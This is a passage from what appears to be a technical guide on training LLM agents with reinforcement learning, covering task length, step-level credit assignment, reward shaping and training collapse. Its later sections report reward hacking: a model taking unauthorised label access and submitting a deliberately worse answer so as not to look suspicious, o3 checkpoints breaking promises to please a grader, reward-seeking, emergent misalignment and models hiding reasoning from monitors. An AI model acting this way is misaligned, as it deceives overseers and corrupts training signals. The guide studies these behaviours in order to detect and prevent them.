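| 8,192 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,288 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,384 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 | 83 |

Training on longer examples made the agent better at recovering from failures. In one task, the agent has to modernise an old Fortran program, and the build must fail before it can repair it. Success on this task rose from two attempts in eight with the shortest examples to seven in eight with the longest.

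The longest examples also made the agent carry on when it should have stopped, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. On a task in the text editor Vim, the version trained on 8,192 tokens succeeded five times in eight and took 13 turns on average. The version trained on 16,384 tokens succeeded three times and took 23 turns. On a web-scraping task, the same change reduced successes from eight to five. In some of the failures, the agent wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

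A drop from five successes to three could be due to chance, since each task had eight attempts and only one model was trained per length. The overall pattern is more convincing. Between the two longest settings, successful rollouts grew from 10.8 to 12.7 turns on average, while the number of successes stayed the same. A sales agent that takes extra turns in this way might reconcile the figures correctly and then keep adjusting them. To discourage this, the developer can include tasks in which the spreadsheet is already correct and the grader rejects any change.

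Dang and colleagues raised successes from 110 to 123 by training on 8,192 tokens first and then on longer examples. Using only the three-quarters of the longer examples that were most predictable to the resulting model gave 126 successes, while a random three-quarters gave 122. Most of the gain therefore came from training in two stages. Selection was more useful for saving time. Training with the most predictable half of the longer examples took 39 hours instead of 51 and produced 122 successes. All of these runs were supervised, and an agent trained with rewards might learn to behave differently.

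### Whether a long task is worth its cost

Developers have no standard figure for how much extra compute a longer task needs. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a forum post about whether training compute rises with task length, finds the evidence inconclusive and notes that starting with easier tasks can save a lot of compute. It is easier to judge whether an agent learns anything from the extra length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts a task as long only if its outcome depends on remembering the state, keeping track of dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions. A developer can therefore check whether early decisions affect what happens later in the task, or whether it is several short tasks in a row.

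Two versions of the sales report each take about 200 actions. In the forty-office report, each office emails one figure, and the agent checks it against the database and enters it in its own cell. A mistake in one office's figure doesn't affect the others. In the returns report, the company has only five offices, but many customers sent goods back. The agent must decide early on whether a return reduces sales in the month of the order or the month of the refund. That choice affects all five totals, the comparison with September and the explanation in the memo. If the choice is wrong, the agent first sees a mismatch with the accounts near the end, and then has to work out which early decision caused it.

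The developer can check this judgement by splitting the report into parts, measuring the agent's pass rate on each part from a correct starting state, and comparing the product of those rates with the pass rate for the whole report. If the agent handles each of the forty offices correctly 99% of the time, the product is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%. A pass rate of 65% for the whole report would then mean that length adds almost nothing except more chances to make a mistake. The returns report might have three parts with pass rates of 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 61%. If the whole report succeeds only 25% of the time, the agent is failing at something that none of the parts contains.

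A second check is to plant a wrong decision early in the rollout and let the agent continue. In the forty-office report, one cell will be wrong and the other 39 will be unaffected. In the returns report, the error will spread unless the agent goes back and corrects it, so the developer can also see whether the agent can recover.

The forty-office report is better split into forty tasks, which give forty scores for the same number of actions as one full rollout. The developer should still run some full reports, because the inbox and spreadsheet look different by the fortieth office, and the agents that Nie and colleagues tested failed when conditions changed in that way. The returns report is worth training on whole, after a warm start and practice on shorter versions with one or two offices. If it were always split, the agent would no longer discover early mistakes late in the task, and learning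 from those discoveries is the main reason to train on it.

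## Giving credit to steps within a long task

It is worth training an agent on the whole of a task like the returns report, but a single final score doesn't show which actions caused a failure. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. One answer is to add process rewards, which are given for intermediate steps. They help in some experiments but not in others, and a badly designed one teaches the agent to collect rewards instead of finishing the task.

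### What one failed report teaches

Suppose a sales report takes 40 actions. At step 12, the agent has the northern office's first email open and writes $412,000 in the spreadsheet without looking for a correction. The other 39 actions are sound. If two of the eight rollouts in the group succeed, GRPO gives this failed one an advantage of −0.58, and every action in it gets the same value:

| Step | Action | Sound? | Advantage |
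|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox | Yes | −0.58 |
| 12 | Write $412,000 for the north | No | −0.58 |
| 30 | Compare the company total with September's | Yes | −0.58 |
| 40 | Send the report to management | Yes | −0.58 |

The other rollouts undo part of the damage. If all eight begin by searching the inbox, the two successes push that action up by 1.73 each and the six failures push it down by 0.58 each, so the pushes cancel. Writing $412,000 and leaving it there happens only in failures, so it becomes less likely. An outcome reward is therefore right on average but noisy. If this was the only rollout in which the agent compared the total with September's, training discourages a useful habit and may need many more groups to restore it.

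### Estimating what each step changed

A developer can add turn-level rewards, which the environment gives right after an action. In the sales office environment, the agent might receive 0.1 whenever a regional total becomes correct, so writing the incorrect total of $412,000 would add no reward. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) attach each reward to the token that ends the agent's turn, because the environment acts only on complete commands.

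PPO can also estimate the value of a step that earns no reward of its own. Its second model, called the critic, predicts the reward still to come, V(h), from the history h so far. The error in that prediction at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

where rₜ is the reward for the step and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the critic predicts a 60% chance of success before step 12 and 15% after it. Then δ is 0 + 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45, while the sound steps come out near zero. PPO calculates a step's advantage from this error and the ones that follow, usually giving later errors less weight.

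A critic can pick out a mistake only if it has learned that the result of that step is a bad sign, and it has to learn this from the final scores. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached 59% on larger worlds with PPO, which uses a critic. The model scored 0% with RLOO, which has no critic and compares each rollout with the average of the others. The result was the opposite on AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps with 457 functions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.8% with a critic and between 53% and 71% with methods that had none. A critic can probably value a few rooms and objects much more easily than a half-finished job across several apps.

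In a simulated office, the developer can measure a step's effect instead of predicting it. The developer saves the office and the agent's history just before and just after step 12, lets the current policy finish the report several times from each point, and compares the results. If six of eight continuations succeed from the first point and one of eight from the second, step 12 changed the chance of success by 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625. The VinePPO method applies this idea throughout a rollout, but three continuations from each point in a 40-action report would add about 2,460 actions, some 60 times the original number.

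### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, searches the existing group for moments when the environment was in exactly the same state, then compares the actions the agent took there. It judges each action by its discounted return, the sum of all rewards from that step to the last step T:

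Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

If the only reward is a final score r, this reduces to γ^(T−t) r, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it. An action followed by a quicker success therefore has a higher return. The state-level advantage has the same form as GRPO's, but the mean and standard deviation cover only the returns from one state s:

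A_state = (Rₜ − mean of returns from s) / (standard deviation of returns from s)

For example, with γ = 0.95, three rollouts all reach the point where the first northern email is on the screen. Rollout A looks for later emails and succeeds. Rollout B unnecessarily opens the calendar, returns to the email, looks for later ones and succeeds. Rollout C writes $412,000 and fails.

| Action with the email on the screen | Actions still to come | Final score | Discounted return | State-level advantage |
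|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look for later emails | 20 | 1 | 0.358 | +0.65 |
| B, first visit: open the calendar | 22 | 1 | 0.324 | +0.42 |
| B, second visit: look for later emails | 20 | 1 | 0.358 | +0.65 |
| C: write $412,000 | 28 | 0 | 0 | −1.72 |

GiGPO adds this to the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout. *State2State* (2026) gives the sum as A = A_rollout + ωA_state, where ω weights the second term. With ω = 1, writing $412,000 gets −1.41 − 1.72, or about −3.1, while any action in rollout C that has no counterpart elsewhere gets only −1.41. The pointless visit to the calendar still gets a positive advantage, because another action at that state is much worse.

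Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO outperforms GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld's household tasks and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with almost no added training time. Agents in these environments often return to the same room or web page. On AppWorld, where agents write their own code, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found little difference. GiGPO scored 25.7 against GRPO's 24.8 on one measure and 19.2 against 20.7 on the other, probably because two rollouts of free-form code rarely pass through an identical state. Matching also ignores what the agent has learned earlier in the rollout. In the example, the screen is the same on rollout B's second visit, but the agent has now seen the calendar.

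### Checking each step by exact rules

When a program can work out the best next action, it can be used to score each step of a task. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for three puzzles. For Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions. For Sudoku, a solver uses the finished grid and the current constraints. For Minesweeper, a program calculates the probability of a mine under each square. At every step, the policy proposes four actions. An action the program recommends scores 1, any other legal action usually scores 0, and an illegal one scores −1. One of the highest-scoring actions is carried out, and the update compares each action's score with the average of the four.

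| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Continuations from each step (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Exact step checks | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

The gains are large, but the step checks rely on a solver that already knows how to do the task. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply imitating the solver, and the methods they did compare used different amounts of compute. Inaccurate scores also reduced success on Sokoban, from 28.4% to 14.6% when the team swapped the scores of 20% of legal actions at random.

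No solver exists for most office work, so the team also tried using a stronger language model in place of one on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. The agent earned credit for tool calls and messages that matched the stronger model's. It succeeded on 46.4% of unseen airline tasks, compared with 34.8% with an outcome reward and 26.1% without training. On telecom tasks, which were not included in training, it succeeded only 22.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% without training. This kind of reward also penalises good actions that the stronger model didn't produce.

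### Denser rewards don't always help

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied only how often rewards arrived. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 TextWorld games, using the games' own rewards for progress. Before training, the model succeeded 29% of the time.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (only on completion) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

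They conclude that dense rewards significantly improve performance, but that the best density depends on the algorithm. The middle row is a reason for more caution, because PPO learned nothing with a reward about every three steps, though it had improved with no intermediate rewards. A developer who tried only that setting would have made the agent worse, even though the added rewards correctly reflected its progress.

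### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Any added reward can change which behaviour earns the most. If the office environment gives a reward of 0.1 each time the agent enters a correct regional total, an agent that enters and deletes the same total ten times earns 1, as much as for finishing the report.

Potential-based shaping removes this loophole. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that measures how far along a state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

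F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential Φ is 0.1 times the number of correct regional totals in the spreadsheet and γ is 1, entering a correct total adds 0.1 to the reward and deleting it subtracts 0.1, so the loop adds nothing. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the developer sets Φ to zero at the end of every rollout, the total reward changes by the same amount for all rollouts from the same starting state. The best policy therefore stays the best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Yuan and colleagues cite that proof but don't claim this for their own step scores, which don't have this form.

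Plain GRPO compares only rollouts' total rewards, so shaping that adds the same amount to every total cancels out. Shaping can still help methods that credit individual steps, such as PPO with a critic that hasn't yet learned to recognise progress.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on the stages of a programming task as well as the final outcome. The agent first writes a plan, and a language model turns it into stages with formal conditions for completing each one. Programs check the conditions that code can decide, and an LLM judge checks the rest. A successful rollout scores 1 and a failed one −1. Completing a stage adds 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, and failing to complete it subtracts the same amount. The best step in a failed rollout therefore scores −0.8, below the 0.5 for an incomplete stage in a successful one. A separate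 rule cuts the score of any empty or repeated command to −1 or less. The stage and command scores apply only in groups where no rollout passes or at least 75% do, and other groups use the outcome alone.

After 30 training steps, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the full system and 49.4% without the penalty for empty and repeated commands. Without the penalty, the agent learned to print text and reread files so that the judge would mark stages as complete, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. Keeping the stage reward small did not prevent this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn small differences into large advantages. If every rollout in a group fails, and half the steps in a stage score −0.8 and half −1.2, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group where four of eight rollouts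 succeed.

The full system also did better than GRPO with an outcome reward alone, which improved for 15 steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 20. The two runs also differed in how they normalised scores, so the stage rewards may not explain all of the difference.

### When training collapses

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) studied this kind of collapse in small models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters. The environments were a simple gambling task, Sokoban, WebShop and Frozen Lake, a grid on which the player may slip. In the gambling task, the agent's reasoning about which option to choose was varied at first. Later the agent repeated a few fixed phrases and its performance fell, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap.

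A drop in the spread of rewards within a group was often an early sign of collapse. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. Runs rarely recovered once the updates suddenly became very large. The most effective remedy was to train only on the tasks with the most varied results. In PPO runs on Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

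The agent's written reasoning on Sokoban also shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Some successful rollouts contained reasoning that didn't match the game, and the outcome reward reinforced it anyway. The RAGEN paper concludes that agents need finer rewards that take reasoning into account, but its experiments don't establish this because none of them trained with such rewards. Agents trained to act without written reasoning did about as well on Sokoban, so the shorter reasoning may not have hurt performance much.

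### The case for outcome rewards alone

Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using only an end-of-task reward, equal to the share of AppWorld's final checks that it passed. The training set had 24 scenarios with three tasks each, and they sampled six rollouts per task, each with up to 40 interactions. Their method, LOOP, compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others, as RLOO does, but reuses rollouts for several updates. Success on new tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%.

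The agent also learned better habits at individual steps, though nobody scored those steps. It read the apps' documentation 1.6 times as often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Words such as "assuming" appeared roughly 30 times less often in its reasoning. The variety of its attempts probably made this possible. In 100 rollouts of one task after training, 98 succeeded, and 94 of those used different sequences of calls. When attempts vary this much, good and bad steps appear in many combinations, so averaging over them can separate the good steps from the bad.

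In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that step rewards mostly make up for having too few rollouts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 AppWorld tasks with an all-or-nothing reward and 32 rollouts per task. Unlike LOOP, they kept the hardest training scenarios. The model reached 86.9% on the standard test, and no other trained model they list did better. Using eight rollouts per task instead of 32 lowered the score by 16.4 points, though that run also used only a quarter as many rollouts in total. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for the final result lowered it by 1.8 points.

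These experiments show that an outcome reward can be enough, but they didn't include step rewards, so they don't show that step rewards are useless. The approach also takes a lot of sampling. The run used about 259,000 rollouts, with 2,880 in each of 90 training steps.

Results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that outcome rewards and stage rewards can produce similar gains. Starting from the same 9-billion-parameter model, Pu and colleagues gained 16.6 points with an outcome reward and a small penalty for producing no usable code change, while the Lean4AgenticRL team gained 20.2 with stage rewards and longer training. The scaffolds and training data also differed, so the 3.6-point gap is weak evidence about the rewards. Pu and colleagues' run didn't collapse, so the collapse in the Lean4AgenticRL team's outcome-only run wasn't inevitable. Pu and colleagues credit their run's stability partly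 to a penalty for drifting from the original model, and removing it lowered the score on AppWorld by 7.0 points. The RAGEN team found that removing the same penalty helped, so developers have to test it on their own tasks.

### When step rewards pay

Running more rollouts per task is the safer first remedy because it doesn't require another grader that the agent could exploit. At a 5% pass rate, going from groups of eight to groups of 32 raises the share of groups with both passes and failures from 34% to 81%. Step rewards are worth building when running that many rollouts is impractical, or when every rollout fails even in large groups and easier versions of the task don't help.

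Stage rewards also need a check that is nearly exact and hard to satisfy without making progress. In the sales office, a program can compare each regional total with the answer key, whatever order the agent works in. Asking a judge whether the agent "investigated discrepancies" is much riskier, because the agent might pass just by opening a few emails. With PPO, the developer can reward correct totals through a potential function. With GRPO, it is better to use stage rewards only in groups where the outcome gives little or no signal, to score every unfinished report below every finished one, and to penalise empty actions.

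The developer should then train one agent with step rewards and one without, using the same compute, and compare how many reports they finish. *The Horizon Gap* warns that the step-level measures used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. One of Yuan and colleagues' own tests shows why the developer should judge by the final result. After training on mathematics and the three puzzles with step checks, a model's average partial score on WebShop rose from 8.3% to 42.0%, but the share of purchases that met every requirement rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%.

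## Finding and preventing reward hacking

An agent's score can rise while the number of jobs it finishes hardly changes, as happened on WebShop. The agent may have improved only at parts of the job, or it may have learned to earn the reward without doing the job, which is reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

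### How an environment invites gaming

The simplest flaw is leaving the answer where the agent can find it. One interviewee warned that a coding agent might search for a published solution, or read a later version of the repository that contains the fix. The sales office would have the same flaw if its shared folder still held the finished October report. An agent could copy the totals and get full marks without learning to reconcile records.

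An agent can pass some tests without solving the task. Suppose the sales agent also has to fill in a reconciliation sheet that explains why the order database shows $6,000 too much for the northern region. The grader adds up the amounts on the sheet and passes it if they total $6,000. A correct sheet lists the two $3,000 orders that appear twice. A sheet with the single line "timing adjustments, $6,000" also passes, though it explains nothing. If the grader ignores side effects, the agent could even change orders in the database to remove the discrepancy.

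The way an agent presents its findings can sway a judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for unwanted behaviour. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and the agent learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted a hidden behaviour in each model under investigation and gave a reward of 1 or 0, but the agent learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

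*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the flaws that allow reward hacking should no longer be seen as separate bugs, each with its own fix, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. A model that can work out what a grader probably checks doesn't have to find each flaw by chance.

### Recent cases and rates

Many documented cases of reward hacking come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information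 about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research also tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. On tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the checkpoints mentioned it in their reasoning in 30–32% of rollouts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%, so some of those actions came with no mention of the grader. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

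None of these figures is a general rate of reward hacking. The o3 tests were designed to provoke it, and the Opus figure measures awareness, which needn't lead to cheating. The trend is also unclear. Barber and Denain reported in January 2026 that models had become less likely to hack over the previous year. METR's later result for GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to rely on that improvement, although detected rates also depend on how good the detection is.

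### Checking before and during training

As a first check before training, the developer should have a strong model attempt each task, then read the successful rollouts as well as the failures, starting with any that are suspiciously short. If the reference solution takes 30 actions and a rollout passes after six, the agent has found either a better method or a flaw. It also helps to instruct the model in some attempts to look for ways to pass without doing the work. Finding no reward hacking in these attempts is only weak evidence that it won't appear later, because training can make a rare trick common.

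During training, the developer should investigate any sudden jump in the score. The cause may be gaming or a real improvement, since an agent that learns to look for emails that correct earlier information may start passing many tasks at once. The best way to tell is to compare rollouts from just before and just after the jump, for example by checking which files the agent opens and how many steps it takes. Language models can do much of the reading. Rosu and Wang had one summarise the agent's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped the summaries into 14 types and tracked how common each type was during training.

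A hidden grader gives a clearer warning. It scores the same rollouts by a different method, and its scores never enter the update. For the reconciliation sheet, the training grader checks only that the explanations add up. The hidden grader looks up each explanation in the order records and confirms that the order really appears twice. An invented training run might produce these results:

| Training step | Pass training grader | Pass hidden grader | Share of rewarded rollouts that fail the hidden grader |
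|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 41% | 38% | 7% |
| 200 | 55% | 49% | 11% |
| 300 | 83% | 50% | 40% |
| 400 | 94% | 47% | 50% |

The last column assumes that every rollout that passes the hidden grader also passes the training grader. At step 400, it is (94 − 47)/94 = 50%. Up to step 200 the two scores rise together, so the agent is mostly learning to reconcile. Between steps 200 and 300, the reward rises by 28 points and the hidden score by one. With 200 rollouts at each step, chance alone would typically move the hidden score by about 3.5 points, so a 33-point gap between the two scores is far too large to be noise. By step 400 the reward even discourages honest effort, because an agent that searches for duplicates and finds only one scores 0, while an agent that writes "timing adjustments" scores 1.

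The hidden grader works only if its flaws differ from the training grader's. If both merely added up the explanations, both scores would rise to 94%. The hidden grader also becomes less independent with use, because a developer who keeps choosing the agent version with the best hidden score is selecting for that score. The developer will eventually need a new grader.

People then have to review some rollouts. Those on which the two graders disagree are the most informative, but reviewers also need a random sample of rewarded rollouts, which can reveal gaming that both graders miss. If 2% of rewarded rollouts contain a hack, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers need the log of actions as well as the finished report. Claude Mythos's deliberately imperfect submission would have looked like honest work to anyone who saw only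 the result.

The last step is to repair the task and train again. In the sales office, the repaired grader would require an order number for every explanation and confirm that the order appears twice. The developer should add the "timing adjustments" sheet to the grader's permanent tests, as an example that must score 0. Training should restart from step 100, before the gap opened, because later versions of the agent have had a lot of practice inventing explanations. The developer then has to run all the checks again. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

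Beyond closing a single gap, Rosu and Wang had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which was harder to game than scoring each one separately. They also added harmless models, because without them the agent raised too many false alarms. In the best version, half of the training used harmless models. The agent scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. For the sales office, the equivalent would be including months in which the emails and the database already agree, so that any adjustment is wrong.

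### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to hack a task may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they first saw it in models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of those models also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. Safety training based on human preferences then removed the misaligned behaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents, where a developer who tested only in conversation would have missed it.

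Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern with other fixes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples, 22.3% were misaligned. In another test, they trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples. This worked much better, but 0.41% of answers to the coding prompt were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

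These experiments used small amounts of supervised training on deliberately bad examples, so they can't show how often reward hacking in a real training run has such effects, but they do show where to look for them. After repairing the reconciliation task, the developer should test the agent on similar bookkeeping jobs, since good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of how the agent behaves when doing bookkeeping.

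### Models that side with the grader

Reward hacking on one task can be a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. Højmark and colleagues study a broader tendency, reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that neither hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model can hack from habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

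Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developer act identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
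2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate(grader rewards f, developer opposes f) − rate(grader opposes f, developer prefers f)

where f is the behaviour. A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters, because a model that learns only that the grader likes f may reasonably assume that users like it too. The researchers used training documents instead of simply stating the preferences in the prompt, since models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

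In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool. The table shows how often two checkpoints from the o3 run broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

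The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the documents about finishing didn't make it dishonest. The 9% figure shows that the model could keep its promise, and that whether it did depended on what it believed would score. In 14 coding tests of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other parties relative to one another stayed roughly flat.

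The same method links reward-seeking to hacking. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On one style choice, the hacking model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, and Redwood thought it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

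The o3 results come from a single run without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, and they don't describe the model that OpenAI released. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear. The two training runs differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. One null result on another model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that training on checkable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

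### Whether variety helps

Training in varied environments looks like a natural defence against reward hacking. The "timing adjustments" trick fails in an office whose grader looks up every order, so an agent that trains in many different offices should gain little from it. Variety also improves capability, which makes it attractive apart from any effect on reward hacking.

Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning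 that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

For example, suppose a developer can run 100,000 rollouts. If they all use a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward in any of them. If the developer splits them evenly across 1,000 environments, the same trick can earn a reward in at most 100 rollouts, which may be too few for the model to learn it. Working out what the grader checks and then supplying it can earn a reward in all 100,000. Careful reading of the records is also useful in every environment, so variety strengthens both good and bad general strategies. Which one becomes dominant depends on how common each is at first and how well it scores.

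The two views are compatible because variety can suppress tricks that depend on one environment while encouraging a general tendency to seek whatever the grader rewards. The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where that goal gives the wrong answer, but Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail here. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as an honest one on every task the developer could add. More environments are still worth building, but the developer should measure reward-seeking at several points in training instead of assuming that variety has prevented it. Each measurement takes about 20 million tokens of training per copy of the model, a fairly small amount for a laboratory.

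### Remedies and their limits

Improving the graders should come first, because other remedies for reward hacking leave the reward for cheating in place. But graders can only discourage cheating where they are used. An agent that reconciles accounts honestly because it expects to be checked loses that reason when it works for a company that doesn't check.

Penalising detected gaming can push an agent towards tricks that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the invented adjustments and gives those rollouts −1, while the rest still earn 1. The trick earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, less than the 0.3 earned by an honest agent that passes 30% of the time. But a trick that escapes the monitor nine times in ten earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favours it over honest work. The number of detected cases falls whether the agent has stopped cheating or switched to tricks that the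 monitor misses. Højmark and colleagues raise a related worry, that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what scores well. It is safer to use detections as a reason to repair the task, and to keep at least one monitor out of the reward.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, then removing that instruction before release. Because the model has permission to hack, learning to do so should be less likely to make it generally dishonest. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, Anthropic's November 2025 study found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using the method in training Claude. The method doesn't stop the hacking itself, so the sales agent would still invent adjustments in training and learn little about reconciling accounts.

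The permission can also trigger misaligned behavior when it appears again after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own outputs, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own outputs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to its effects. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that didn't reason first, 6.3% with answers from one that did, and 3.1% when the training data also included the reasoning. Anthropic's models also reasoned during training, which may help explain its better results, though nobody has repeated these tests with full reinforcement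 learning.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a more deliberate version. Because flawed training may produce some bad motivation, the developer would try to choose which one. They would prepare the model so that any hacking most likely strengthens a harmless form of reward-seeking instead of something worse, such as a drive for long-term power. This might limit the damage from a flaw that nobody finds, but it would also cultivate the tendency that Højmark and colleagues warn about.

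### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes reveals a hack. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommends reading such reasoning to catch an intent to misbehave, and describes the method as promising but possibly fragile.

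Monitoring has since become less dependable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

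One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems of about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide reasoning in ordinary use.

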